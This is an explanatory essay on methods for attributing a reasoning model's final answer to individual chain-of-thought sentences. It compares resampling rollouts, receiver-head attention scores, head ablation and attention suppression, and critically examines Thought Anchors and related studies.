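# Attributing a Language Model's Answer to Its Reasoning Steps: How Valid Are Attention and Resampling Methods?

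## Reasoning traces, steps, and what it means to attribute an answer to a step

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out intermediate text, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before it gives its final answer. The trace usually reads like rough working, in which the model restates the problem, tries a calculation, expresses doubt about it and starts again. Traces can be long. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) collected traces from a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on ten hard mathematics problems. The traces averaged 144 sentences, or about 4,200 tokens (words or pieces of words).

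Attributing an answer to a step means scoring each unit of the trace, usually a sentence or a paragraph, by how much it contributed to the answer. A developer who knows which sentence led to a wrong solution can look for the fault there, and training methods that reward individual steps depend on identifying which steps to reward.

Reading the trace is a poor way to get such scores. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) gives two sentences that look equally important, both from one model's solution to a competition geometry problem. One raises a possible error in the problem setup, and the other raises a possible error in the coordinates of point A. The sentence about the setup did not change the model's chance of reaching its final answer, but the sentence about point A, which led the model to find a sign error, raised that chance from about 52% to about 94%.

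### How a model writes a trace

A language model produces text one token at a time. It runs all the text so far through its layers once (a forward pass) and outputs a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the more likely it is to come next. The software converts the logits into probabilities, samples one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the model again.

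The sampling temperature, T, controls how strongly sampling favours the most likely token. The probability of token i is exp(zᵢ/T) divided by the sum of exp(zⱼ/T) over all tokens j, where zᵢ is the logit of token i. If there are only two tokens, with logits 2 and 1, the more likely one is chosen 73% of the time at T = 1 and 84% of the time at T = 0.6, the setting Bogdan and colleagues used. As T approaches zero, the probability of choosing the most likely token approaches 1.

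Earlier text influences a later token through attention. For each token, an attention head assigns weights that add up to one across that token and the ones before it, then brings in information from each in proportion to its weight. That information comes from the list of numbers the model has computed at each position, which already reflects the text before it. The DeepSeek model has 48 layers with 40 heads in each, so even a short trace involves a great many weights.

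A language model carries only the text from one forward pass to the next. *State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) compares the model to a person working on a problem at a whiteboard, whose memory resets every ten seconds and who may add one word to the board in each interval. Real systems also keep a cache of earlier computations, but this only saves time, since the model could rebuild everything in it from the tokens. The trace as a whole therefore matters a good deal, but this doesn't show which of its sentences matter.

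Much of mechanistic interpretability, the study of a network's internal workings, concentrates on a single forward pass. For a fixed input that pass is deterministic, and a researcher can follow it from prompt to output. But a 4,200-token trace takes about 4,200 passes, with a random draw after each, and an account of one pass explains only one token. Bogdan and colleagues call that framework too fine-grained for models that use their own output as input. They work with sentences instead, which are more coherent than tokens and less likely than paragraphs to combine several reasoning steps. Du and colleagues split traces at blank lines. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) also object that a trace is only one sample of what the model might have written, so a causal account of that trace alone may mostly describe chance. They keep the trace up to some point, let the model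 continue from there many times, and compare where the continuations end. Each continuation, run through to a final answer, is called a rollout.

### An invented trace

Suppose a model gets this problem: a tank holds 240 litres; a quarter of the water leaks out on Monday and a third of the rest on Tuesday; how much is left? It writes:

1. A quarter of 240 is 60, so 180 litres remain.
2. Careful, Tuesday's loss is a third of the rest, not a third of 240.
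3. A third of 180 is 60, and 180 − 60 = 120.
4. Check: 120 + 60 + 60 = 240.
5. So 120 litres are left.

An easy mistake is to take a third of 240, which leads to the answer 100. Suppose that, of 100 rollouts started just before the reminder in step 2, 60 end in 120 and 40 end in 100, and that with the reminder in place the split is 95 to 5.

KL divergence measures the difference between those two sets of answers as a single number. For distributions P and Q, it is the sum, over every possible answer a, of P(a) · ln[P(a)/Q(a)]. If P is the split without the reminder and Q is the split with it, the divergence is 0.6 · ln(0.6/0.95) + 0.4 · ln(0.4/0.05), or about 0.56. Swapping P and Q changes the result to about 0.33. Identical distributions give zero.

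A KL score has no sign, so it would be just as large if the reminder had pushed the model towards a wrong answer. Du and colleagues point out that shifts in probability among irrelevant answers can also inflate it. They prefer what reinforcement learning calls the advantage, the signed change in the probability of one chosen outcome when the step is added to the trace. For the answer 120, the reminder's advantage is +0.35.

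### Five questions about one step

"How much did this step contribute?" can mean at least five things. Does the written argument break without the step? Does later text attend to it? Does deleting it make the words that follow less likely? Does the answer change if the model regenerates the trace from that point? And does the step accurately describe what led the model to its answer? The table gives invented but ordinary results for the first four.

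| Step | Argument breaks without it? | Attention from later text | Drop in likelihood of later words after deletion | Rollouts ending in 120, before and after the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. 180 litres remain | Yes | High | Large | 60% → 60% |
| 2. A third of the rest, not of 240 | No, the problem already says so | Low | Moderate | 60% → 95% |
| 3. 180 − 60 = 120 | Yes | High | Large | 95% → 98% |
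| 4. Check | No | High | None | 98% → 98% |
| 5. 120 litres are left | No | High | Small | 98% → 98% |

The 180 in step 3 comes from the calculation in step 1, so deleting that calculation leaves a number with no visible source, and the model assigns the later words a much lower probability. Yet regenerating from that point changes nothing, because the model works out the 180 again nearly every time. Du and colleagues describe the same effect with a Boolean expression that a strong model evaluates correctly from any starting point. A step that computes one sub-expression is logically necessary but has an advantage of zero. They consider the zero correct, because the step added nothing to what the model was already going to do.

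The reminder in step 2 is the reverse case. A marker would not object if it were left out, but it decides the answer in about a third of the rollouts. Bogdan and colleagues found a real trace of this kind, on the question of how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model's expected accuracy fell from sentence 6 to sentence 12 as the model pursued the wrong answer, 20. It then jumped at sentence 13, where the model began converting the number to decimal instead, which led to the correct answer, 19.

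Of all the steps, step 5 best predicts the answer, since a trace that contains it almost always ends in 120, but it does little to cause that answer. When Macar and colleagues had a model screen résumés, the sentence "Therefore, the answer is no" coincided with a "no" 99% of the time, yet its causal effect was minuscule because the earlier text had already determined the answer.

Besides giving different results, deletion and regeneration address different causal questions. Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, place causal questions about traces on three levels: the model's internal representations, the distribution of traces it might write, and the one trace a user actually sees. Scoring the existing words after a deletion concerns that one trace, while regeneration concerns the distribution. A user who asks why this sentence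 appeared in this trace may want deletion, but one who asks whether the model would have reached the answer anyway needs regeneration.

None of the table's columns can show whether a step's text gives the real cause. Suppose the model wrote its reminder only because a stray line in the prompt gave 120 as the expected answer. The reminder would still move the rollouts from 60% to 95%, but the reason given in its text would be the wording of the problem, not the stray line.

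### Direct and total effect

The reminder changes the answer by changing step 3. Causal inference has terms for this, which come largely from Pearl's *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2001). *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020), which brought mediation analysis to language models, repeats Pearl's example. A drug acts on a disease but also gives patients headaches. They take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin also acts on the disease. The drug's total effect is the whole change in the disease when patients take the drug. Its direct effect is the change when they take the drug but their aspirin use stays the same. Its indirect effect is the change it causes through the aspirin, which is the mediator.

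In a trace, the later steps are the mediators. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) measures the direct effect of step k by changing it, keeping every later step as it was in the original run, and measuring how far the outcome moves. The mediated effect is the total effect minus the direct effect. If someone replaces the reminder with "Tuesday's loss is a third of 240" but keeps steps 3 to 5 unchanged, the model will almost certainly still answer 120, because step 5 contains that answer. So the reminder's direct effect on the answer is near zero, although its total effect is large. Its direct effect on the words of step 3, which come next, may be considerable.

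As the example shows, pinning can make the edited trace contradict itself. Macar and colleagues call text off-policy when the model would not plausibly have written it at that point, and on-policy when it would. A measurement on off-policy text may partly reflect how the model handles inconsistency.

The direct and mediated effects add up to the total by construction if the mediated effect is defined as the remainder, but they may not if the indirect effect is measured separately, because language models are not linear. In their study of gender bias in GPT-2 and similar models, Vig and colleagues found that the separately measured effects came close to the total, a result they call surprising.

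*Making Reasoning Matter* (2024) applies this vocabulary to the whole written chain, treating it as the mediator between question and answer. This tests whether the reasoning affects the answer at all, but not which part of it does. For single steps, Bogdan and colleagues measure the total effect by resampling. They also try to measure the direct effect by blocking attention to a sentence and observing how the later words change.

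### Faithful attributions, faithful traces and plausible explanations

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) draws the standard distinction between plausible explanations, which people find convincing, and faithful ones, which accurately reflect how the model reached its prediction. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human ratings can measure only plausibility, because anyone who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would not need the explanation. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People using it would make better decisions, because highlighted content words look more convincing and appear only with correct outputs, but they would learn nothing about how the model works.

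The word "faithful" has two meanings here. An attribution is faithful if its scores match what influences the model, and a trace is faithful if its text accurately describes what led the model to its answer. In the stray-line example, a method that gives the reminder a high score produces a faithful attribution of an unfaithful trace. A trace can also be faithful while a bad method attributes the answer entirely to the arithmetic check.

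Levy and colleagues use the Catalan numbers (1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42) to argue that reasoning text is not a faithful explanation. The rule for each new number uses all the earlier ones, so a program that writes out the sequence needs the first five to get 42, but those five numbers don't explain how it got there. The program could even write 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52 and subtract ten whenever it reads a number back, and a reader who took the text at face value would be wrong about every entry. The example supports a weaker conclusion, that text can be necessary for a computation without explaining it. How often real traces fail in this way is an empirical question.

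Faithfulness also depends on which of the five questions a score is used to answer. The calculation in step 1 should get a high score for deletion and a zero for regeneration. Faithfulness is a matter of degree, too. Jacovi and Goldberg expect any explanation to lose some information, so a determined critic can always find a counterexample. They recommend asking how faithful a method is, for which models and on which inputs.

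### What each method needs

Regeneration requires the least access to the model. A researcher only needs to have the model continue a partial trace, without seeing its weights or output probabilities. This is still impossible if the provider hides the model's traces or does not let the model continue text a user has started. The method also takes a lot of compute, since 100 rollouts at each of the 144 sentences in an average trace add up to 14,400 continuations.

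Deleting a step and scoring the words that follow requires only the model's log probabilities for text the researcher supplies. Wei and colleagues call their version black-box for this reason. In its basic form, it takes roughly one forward pass per unit of the question and trace and generates no new text. Methods that read or block attention require the model's weights, which in practice means using an open-weight model or working at the company that trained it. With the weights, reading attention takes little compute, since one forward pass over a finished trace yields the attention weights of every head.

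## Measuring which steps receive attention

To score reasoning steps by attention, a researcher records how much weight each step receives from later tokens and treats the steps with the most weight as the important ones. Whether high weight indicates importance depends on what an attention weight measures.

### From a weight to a contribution

In every layer the model holds a vector (a list of numbers) for each token. An attention head multiplies that vector by three learned matrices to produce a query, a key and a value. The weight that token i places on token j is

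aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ · kₘ / √d)

where qᵢ is the query of token i, kⱼ is the key of token j, d is the number of entries in each, and the sum runs over every token m up to and including i. The head then outputs

oᵢ = W · Σⱼ aᵢⱼ vⱼ

where vⱼ is the value vector of token j and W is a further learned matrix. The model adds this output, along with those of the other heads in the layer, to token i's own vector. Researchers call the running total the residual stream, because each layer adds to it instead of replacing it.

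Token j therefore contributes W · aᵢⱼvⱼ to the head's output, and the attention weight aᵢⱼ is only one factor in that product. Suppose a head places 0.8 of its attention weight on a token whose value vector has length 0.1, and 0.2 on a token whose value vector has length 2. Before the multiplication by W, the contributions have lengths 0.08 and 0.4, so the token with less weight contributes five times as much. The contributions of two heavily weighted tokens can also cancel out if their value vectors point in opposite directions.

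Whatever the head adds then passes through the later layers, which may amplify it or leave it unused. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) present *FROST*, a method for shortening traces, and derive an upper bound on the effect of a step that receives little attention. If the step's weight is at most ε, its effect on the output is at most ε multiplied by several constants, including one per layer that limits how much that layer can magnify a difference. They treat the constants as roughly fixed and conclude that the model effectively skips low-attention sentences. But the per-layer constants multiply together. Phi-4-Reasoning, one of their models, has 40 layers, and if each could magnify a difference by 1.5, the product would be about 11 million. The bound shows that a step with a weight of exactly zero has no effect, but it puts almost no limit on the effect of a step with a weight of 0.001.

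The attention weight on a step also does not show which step's content the head collects, because a token's vector already reflects earlier text. In the tank problem, the tokens of the arithmetic check in step 4 may hold much of what the model computed in step 1, so a head that attends to step 4 may be collecting the content of step 1.

A step can also matter without receiving much later attention. Once the reminder in step 2 has led the model to write "a third of 180" in step 3, step 3 can supply all the information needed for the remaining tokens. The reminder then receives little attention, even if it strongly influenced the answer.

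### The dispute of 2019

Researchers debated whether attention explains a model's predictions well before reasoning models existed. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) studied small recurrent networks, which process a text word by word. Each network had a single attention layer that combined the words into a prediction, such as whether a film review was positive. Researchers often displayed these attention weights as a heat map over the text and took the highlighted words to be the reasons for the prediction.

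Jain and Wallace first compared attention weights with other measures of importance, such as how much the prediction changed when they left out a word, and found mostly weak correlations. They then kept the trained network fixed and, for many inputs, found a very different set of weights that left the prediction almost unchanged. In one negative review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the alternative weights highlighted uninformative words such as "was", yet the predictions were practically identical. They argued that if two incompatible sets of weights give the same prediction, nobody should present either one as the reason for it.

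Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They objected that Jain and Wallace's search set the weights separately for every input, whereas a trained network computes them from the input. A fair rival would be a whole model that had learned to produce the alternative weights. When they trained such models, they found much less divergence on some datasets than the input-by-input search had suggested. Replacing the learned weights with uniform ones hardly reduced accuracy on several datasets, so attention contributed little there and those datasets could not settle the question. A simpler network that processed each word separately performed better with the original weights than with the rival ones, which suggests that the original weights held information about which words mattered. They also argued that a second explanation does not make the first one false,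 so Jain and Wallace had shown at most that attention is not the only possible explanation.

The complaint about free parameters applies fully to long traces. Overwriting a reasoning model's attention puts the model into a state it might never reach by itself, which is a problem for methods that block attention. The test with uniform weights matters less here. In a recurrent network, attention may be superfluous because the recurrence also carries information from word to word. In the models discussed here, attention is the only route from one token to another within a forward pass, so they must rely on attention as a whole. It is still an open question whether they rely on a few selected heads.

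How far the result about alternative heat maps applies to reasoning traces depends on what the researcher holds fixed. A model with 1,920 heads surely allows many attention patterns that lead to the same answer, since its own rollouts reach the same answer through different texts. It allows far fewer if the alternative must also reproduce the model's probabilities for each of 4,200 tokens. Jain and Wallace's comparison of attention with other measures applies most directly, and on traces, too, the correlation between attention and resampling is positive but weak.

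Long traces raise another problem, because an early step influences which later steps the model writes. The attention weights on a finished trace cannot capture that influence, since the model computes all of them on the one text it wrote. Neither side of the 2019 debate had to face this problem, because the networks they studied received a fixed text that did not depend on the weights.

### Finding the receiver heads

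For an average trace, the attention heads of the 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model produce about 17 billion attention weights. Bogdan and colleagues reduce these weights to one score per sentence. They conjecture that a few heads concentrate on important sentences, and that these heads, once found, can be used to locate those sentences. The figures below come from the June 2025 version of their paper.

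The researchers ran the model ten times on each of 1,000 problems from MATH, a widely used set of competition questions, and picked ten problems that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time. They kept one correct and one incorrect trace for each problem, for 20 in all. They analysed only the sentences that came before the model settled on an answer, which they defined as the point where more than 98% of rollouts agreed.

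1. For one head and one trace, average the token-by-token weights in blocks. The entry for a later sentence s and an earlier sentence r is the mean weight over all pairs of a token in s and a token in r.
2. For each sentence r, average the entries in its column, which gives the attention it receives from the rest of the trace. Count only pairs at least four sentences apart, because adjacent sentences attend to each other heavily. The result is the sentence's vertical-attention score.
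3. Compute the kurtosis of these scores. Kurtosis is high when a few scores lie far above the others.
4. Average the head's kurtosis over the 20 traces, rank all 1,920 heads, and keep the top 16 as receiver heads.
5. Score each sentence by its mean vertical attention over those 16 heads.

Kurtosis is the average of the fourth power of each score's distance from the mean, measured in standard deviations. A bell curve has a kurtosis of 3. If one sentence in 100 gets all the attention, the kurtosis is about 98, and if the attention is split equally among ten sentences, it is about 8.

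Because kurtosis divides by the standard deviation, it depends on the shape of a head's attention to the trace but not on the amount. A head that places 0.3 of its weight on one sentence and none on the others has the same kurtosis as a head that places 0.003 on that sentence, none on the others, and the remaining 0.997 on the prompt.

Kurtosis also depends on the number of sentences in the trace. A single peak among 50 sentences gives a kurtosis of 48, about half the value for the same peak among 100. *Thought Anchors in Reasoning vs Non-Reasoning Models*, which looks for receiver heads in two other models, warns of this and adds that the result also depends on how the text is split into sentences. Within one trace, every head is scored on the same sentences, so differences in length don't distort the ranking of heads. But longer traces can weigh more in an average across traces, and a comparison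 of two models that wrote different traces is hard to interpret.

The choice of 16 heads is a convention. Bogdan and colleagues used 32 heads in their case study and 64 when they compared attention with resampling. They also used 64 when they repeated the analysis on R1-Distill-Llama-8B, because the differences between kinds of sentence were more pronounced with 64. The same kinds of sentence ranked highest, but choosing a cut-off because it gives clearer results tends to make an effect look larger than it is.

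### What the selected heads have in common

Selecting the most sharply peaked heads guarantees that the selected heads have peaks. Even if all 1,920 heads distributed attention at random, 16 of them would still rank as the most peaked. So the pictures of receiver heads, in which a few sentences stand out as dark vertical stripes, are not evidence of anything by themselves.

Bogdan and colleagues therefore checked whether the same heads have the highest kurtosis on different problems. They computed each head's kurtosis separately on two halves of the problems, and the two sets of scores correlated at r = .67. A head with peaked attention on one half tends to have it on the other, which chance selection would not produce.

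They also found that the receiver heads' peaks largely fall on the same sentences. They correlated the vertical-attention scores sentence by sentence for every pair among the top 16 heads, and the average correlation was .60, compared with .45 for randomly chosen heads. The way the heads were selected does not guarantee this result, since two heads that each had one peak in a different place would correlate at about zero.

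But heads chosen without regard to their peaks already correlate at .45, so something common to much of the model accounts for a good part of the pattern. That common factor could be the sentences' importance, position or punctuation. Bogdan and colleagues write that the convergence is consistent with the existence of important sentences that the heads identify, which is fair because it leaves the other causes open.

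In a forum post about the paper, Bogdan and Macar give examples of sentences that receive high attention from these heads in the trace for the problem about the binary digits of 66666. They list sentences 20, 34, 42, 46, 59 and 64. Sentence 20 is "Let me compute each term", sentence 46 announces a check of the calculations, and sentence 59 is "That seems correct." These sentences open or close a stretch of work, much like headings. Sentence 13, the turning point of the trace, is not among the examples. At least two explanations fit the same attention pattern. A model might well attend to headings to keep track of a long text, even if they did not determine the answer. Or the tokens of "That seems correct" may hold a summary of the whole check, so that attention to that sentence is really attention to the dozen sentences before it.

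#### Reasoning models against base models

If receiver heads serve reasoning, training a model to reason might sharpen them. Bogdan and colleagues ran the same traces through the base version of Qwen-14B, which was not trained on reasoning traces, and picked the base model's 16 most peaked heads. Compared with the base model, the reasoning model gave up to 1.8 times as much attention to the most attended sentences and less to the least attended ones.

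The paper's introduction presents this as a general difference between reasoning models and base models, but the appendix calls the conclusion "somewhat tenuous" because the same comparison on the Llama model showed no difference. Another weakness in the design is that the base model was processing text in a style it would rarely write, while the reasoning model was processing its own output. Unfamiliar text alone might make attention more diffuse.

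Other evidence leans towards the null result. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, found that finetuning changes attention behaviour little or not at all, although they studied inactive heads, not heads that focus on steps. *Thought Anchors in Reasoning vs Non-Reasoning Models* compares a 4-billion-parameter Qwen reasoning model with Gemma-3-4B-IT, an instruction-tuned model from Google. The reasoning model did not have a higher proportion of receiver heads. Its receiver heads were concentrated in the late layers, while Gemma's were sparse and mostly in the early layers. This contrast cannot be attributed to reasoning training either, because the models come from different companies and differ in many other ways.

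Even the late-layer pattern is inconsistent. Bogdan and colleagues saw it in their Qwen model but not in R1-Distill-Llama-8B. However, in *understanding reasoning with thought anchors and probes*, a five-day training project, JeaniceK, Robbins and Taraz found receiver heads concentrated in roughly layers 19 to 31 of the same Llama model when it reasoned about invented criminal cases. Heads with peaked attention therefore seem to occur outside mathematics too, but their location in the network may vary with the task or the details of the measurement.

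### Position, sentence length and attention sinks

A sentence can receive attention for reasons unrelated to its content, the simplest being its position in the trace. If a head spread its weight evenly over everything written so far, the 500th token would give each earlier token about 1/500 of its attention, and the 4,000th would give each about 1/4,000. Only sentences near the start of the trace receive the larger shares, so in a trace of 4,200 tokens, a sentence a tenth of the way through would score more than twice as high as one nine tenths of the way through.

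Bogdan and colleagues describe this dilution in an appendix, along with an opposite effect. Tokens attend more to recent text, so a late sentence scores higher because all the sentences after it are fairly close. They see no reason why the two effects should be equal. They correct for position only by leaving out the nearest sentences, and they acknowledge that this does not fully solve the problem. They report seeing no sign in exploratory analyses that position invalidates their results, but they give no figures, and they list position among the paper's limitations.

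In the legal project, JeaniceK and colleagues averaged the attention to each sentence over the full trace. Recent sentences scored high whatever their importance, and most of the sentences that mattered under resampling received below-average attention. This was an average over attention in general, so it does not refute the idea that selected heads do better. It does show that a simple average is likely to measure mainly how recent a sentence is.

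An experiment on a related problem suggests that the right correction for position varies from model to model. In *Position Bias Correction Is Insufficient for One-Pass Attention Sorting*, Tang, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave models about 166 documents, one of which contained the answer to a question. They summed the attention each document received from the first word of the model's output, sorted the documents so that the most attended came last, and asked the question again. They also tried subtracting or dividing out an estimate of how attention varies with position.

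With one Llama-2 model, sorting documents by uncorrected attention moved the right document to an average position of 164.86, almost the end, and accuracy rose from 73% to 95%. Correcting for position made no difference. With a second model, which strongly favoured recent text, uncorrected sorting raised accuracy from 36% to 47%, and sorting with the correction raised it to 56%. Repeating the uncorrected sort five times raised it to 71%. An automated research system ran the study and wrote most of the text, with human review. The system tuned the correction on the same data it reports, so the gain from correcting may be overstated.

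The result for the first model is nonetheless good evidence that attention totals can follow content, as Wiegreffe and Pinter maintained. But the task was much easier than attributing an answer to steps in a trace, because exactly one document mattered and the model had not written any of the documents. In a trace, the model writes the steps, which depend on one another and repeat each other's content.

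Averaging attention over a sentence's tokens makes its score depend on its length. Suppose each later token places 0.08 of its weight on a single token in an earlier sentence, perhaps a number it needs, and nothing on the rest of that sentence. The score is 0.02 if the sentence has 4 tokens and 0.002 if it has 40, even though the later text uses the number in the same way. Averaging therefore favours short sentences like "That seems correct", while adding up the weights would favour long ones. JeaniceK and colleagues raise the same worry about their own averages and suggest measuring attention to the tokens that express each sentence's main claim.

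A head's attention weights must sum to one, so the weight has to go somewhere even when no token is useful to the head. Often nearly all of it goes to the first token of the input, called an attention sink. *Surgical Repair of Collapsed Attention Heads* (2026) cites Gu and colleagues as reporting this behaviour in over 70% of heads. If the sink's value vector is short, this weight adds almost nothing to the output, which makes sinks the clearest case of attention without contribution.

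The first token of the input belongs to the prompt, so a matrix of the trace's sentences should exclude it, but sinks can still distort the selection of heads. Because kurtosis doesn't depend on scale, a head that places 98% of its weight on the first token can qualify as a receiver head because of how it distributes the other 2%. Sinks can also form elsewhere in the text, and Sandoval-Segura and colleagues found that a test based only on the first token misses more than 7% of inactive heads on average. If a full stop or line break inside a trace served as a sink, its sentence would appear as a dark stripe in every head that used it, exactly like a sentence that the rest of the trace depends on. Multiplying each weight by the length of its value vector before averaging would expose many such cases with little extra computation.

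### Removing the heads

The evidence so far is observational. To test whether receiver heads contribute to reasoning, Bogdan and colleagues ablated (disabled) them and had the model solve 32 MATH problems that the intact model solved between 10% and 90% of the time. They ran each problem 16 times with a limit of 16,384 tokens, and counted a run as wrong if it reached the limit without an answer. As a control, they disabled the same number of other heads in the same layers, because receiver heads cluster in late layers, which might matter more or less than others.

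| Heads disabled | Accuracy without receiver heads | Accuracy without control heads |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.1% | 64.1% |
| 256 (13% of all heads) | 48.8% | 52.7% |
| 512 (27% of all heads) | 27.7% | 37.3% |

Disabling 128 receiver heads or 128 control heads did not significantly change accuracy. With 512 heads disabled, the accuracy gap of almost ten points between the two conditions was statistically significant (p = .02), and it remained after unfinished runs were excluded.

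This is some evidence that heads with peaked attention matter more than others, but it is only loosely related to the sentence scores. Those scores come from 16 heads, while the test that found a difference removed 512. Removing the top 128, which include all 16, had no detectable effect. Bogdan and colleagues suggest, plausibly, that long traces give the model many chances to correct errors and compensate. If so, the experiment cannot show that the 16 heads are necessary.

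In some late layers, more than half the heads were on the list of 512, which left too few others to serve as random controls. Bogdan and colleagues used the heads with the lowest kurtosis in those layers, and some heads ended up in both groups. They matched the groups by layer but not by how much the heads contribute to the model's output. If the controls included more heads that mostly attend to a sink, the receiver heads would look important merely because they were active.

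Even if the gap is entirely real, it concerns heads, while the method is used to make claims about sentences. Disabling a head removes everything it does at every token of the trace, including its attention to sentences nobody would call important. The drop in accuracy might come from any part of that. Connecting the drop to a particular sentence would require removing only the head's attention to that sentence.

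Quirke (2026), in *Ablation-Reversible Heads Don't Transfer*, gives a reason to be careful even with much stronger evidence than exists for receiver heads. Quirke studied heads in three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, across five kinds of computation. These heads passed three checks: the behaviour failed without the head, the head's activations encoded the relevant quantity linearly, and restoring the head brought the behaviour back. Yet copying their activations into a different prompt routinely failed to transfer the computation. Receiver heads have passed only a version of the first check, and only as a group of several hundred.

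A more direct test would be to disable the receiver heads, regenerate the traces, and measure which kinds of sentence still affect the answer. If these heads transmit the influence of planning sentences, disabling them should make those sentences matter less. In one informal trial, on a single problem with 12 rollouts, the importance of planning sentences under resampling instead roughly doubled, while that of calculations fell. Disabling random heads also raised the importance of planning sentences, and it reduced the importance of every other kind of sentence to about zero. Twelve rollouts are far too few to settle the question, and Bogdan and colleagues warn that resampling scores become unreliable when based on fewer than about ten alternatives to a sentence. Still, the trial does not support the simple explanation that receiver heads carry a planning sentence's influence to the rest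 of the trace.

### Attention scores in use

Other researchers have nevertheless begun to use attention as a stand-in for importance. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026), a paper on making it harder to copy a reasoning model by training on its traces, identifies receiver heads in a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model by their kurtosis and treats the highest-scoring sentences as the influential ones. It then observes that many influential sentences are about planning or self-reflection. Because it selected these sentences by attention alone, this observation describes which sentences receive attention, and the paper assumes that they are influential.

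Luo and colleagues go further by changing the model's attention formula. They add 1 to the denominator, so that a head's weights no longer have to add up to one and small weights can fall towards zero, and then finetune the model on worked mathematics problems. On average, the resulting models used about 70% fewer tokens than the originals and were 26.7% more accurate. These large gains don't show that the low-attention steps were dispensable, because finetuning on worked solutions can also shorten and improve a model's reasoning.

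Luo and colleagues also report that low-attention steps often consist of verification and self-checking, which conflicts with Bogdan and colleagues' finding that self-checking sentences are among those that receiver heads attend to most. The two studies use different models and measure attention differently. Luo and colleagues measure attention from the point where the final answer begins, while Bogdan and colleagues average it over all later sentences of the trace. An arithmetic check may be useful to the model for the next forty sentences but not when it states the answer. Anyone who reports that a step "received high attention" therefore has to specify which heads and which later tokens the attention came from.

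## Blocking attention to a step

Attention weights on a finished trace are only observations, so they cannot show whether the later text depended on a step. Bogdan and colleagues therefore also block all later tokens from attending to a step and measure how much the model's predictions for the later text change. They call this attention suppression and use it to map which sentences in a trace depend on which earlier ones.

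Blocking attention, which interpretability researchers call attention knockout, is older than reasoning models. Geva and colleagues used it in 2023 to study how language models recall facts. *Back to the Question* (Huynh, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) applies it to a model that answers questions about images.

### The procedure

1. Run the model once over the finished trace and store its probability distribution for every token.
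2. Choose a step. In every layer and every head, set to zero the attention that later tokens give to the tokens of that step.
3. Run the model again over exactly the same text, without generating anything.
4. For each later token, compute the KL divergence between the two distributions and take its logarithm.
5. Average these logarithms over the tokens of each later sentence. The result is the effect of the chosen step on that sentence.

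Blocking attention in a 144-sentence trace takes 145 forward passes and gives a score for each of the trace's 10,296 pairs of sentences. Resampling the same trace takes 14,400 rollouts.

In the tank problem, blocking step 1 hides the calculation that left 180 litres. Step 3 begins "A third of 180 is 60", and the 180 should become much harder to predict, since the model would have to work it out again from the problem. The rest of the step should hardly change, because the model can calculate 60 from "a third of 180" and copy the step's second 180 from the first. The dependence therefore appears at one or two tokens.

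Averaging logarithms keeps a few extreme tokens from dominating the matrix, but a reasoning step often depends on an earlier one through exactly one number, and this averaging makes such a dependence easy to miss. Suppose a later sentence has ten tokens, with a divergence of 1 at the number and 0.0001 at the other nine. The plain average is 0.1, but averaging the logarithms and converting back gives about 0.00025. A sentence with a divergence of 0.001 at every token scores four times as high, although none of its words became much harder to predict.

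### What blocking does to a head

Masking normally sets a blocked token's score to minus infinity, which makes its attention weight exactly zero. The head's other weights then grow, because the total must still be one.

Suppose a head gives three tokens weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and a researcher blocks the first. Dividing the remaining weights by their sum gives 0, 0.6 and 0.4. If the first token's value vector was zero, the head's output (before the multiplication by W) was 0.3v₂ + 0.2v₃, where v₂ and v₃ are the other tokens' value vectors. After blocking, the output is 0.6v₂ + 0.4v₃, which is twice as large. The predictions may therefore change substantially even though the blocked token added nothing to the head's output.

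More generally, if the blocked token had weight a and value vector v, and m is the weighted average of the other value vectors after blocking, the head's output changes by

a · (m − v)

The change is large when the blocked content differs from what the head attends to instead, and zero when the two are the same. If a full stop inside a step is an attention sink, v is close to zero and a may be close to one, so the step can get a high score just because of its punctuation. Conversely, a step that a head uses heavily can get a score near zero if other tokens hold the same content.

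Setting the weight to zero after the softmax, without rescaling the others, would avoid the first problem. The weights would be 0, 0.3 and 0.2, and blocking a token whose value vector is zero would change nothing. But the weights would then add up to 0.5, although they always added up to 1 in training. Bogdan and colleagues describe their intervention as masking, which usually means that the remaining weights are rescaled.

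### The two assumptions

Bogdan and colleagues state two assumptions behind the method. The first is that a token's logits accurately capture the meaning of its sentence. But logits are predictions about wording, so if blocking a step makes "Therefore" more likely than "So" at the start of a later sentence, the divergence rises even though the meaning hasn't changed.

A change of meaning can also have little effect on the score, because the model predicts each word of a sentence from the original words before it. Without the reminder in step 2, the model might have written "A third of 240 is 80". Instead, the procedure records a lower probability for "180" and then supplies "180" anyway, so the remaining words are as predictable as before.

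The second assumption is that suppression does not push the model into abnormal behaviour. Bogdan and colleagues list as a limitation that the method effectively requires the model to process out-of-distribution information, meaning input unlike anything in its training. In their trace about the binary digits of 66666, sentence 13 proposes calculating the number's decimal value, which no earlier sentence mentions, and sentence 14 is "Let's try that approach to cross-verify." With sentence 13 blocked, the model has to predict a reference to a proposal it cannot attend to. Some of the divergence may come from that mismatch alone.

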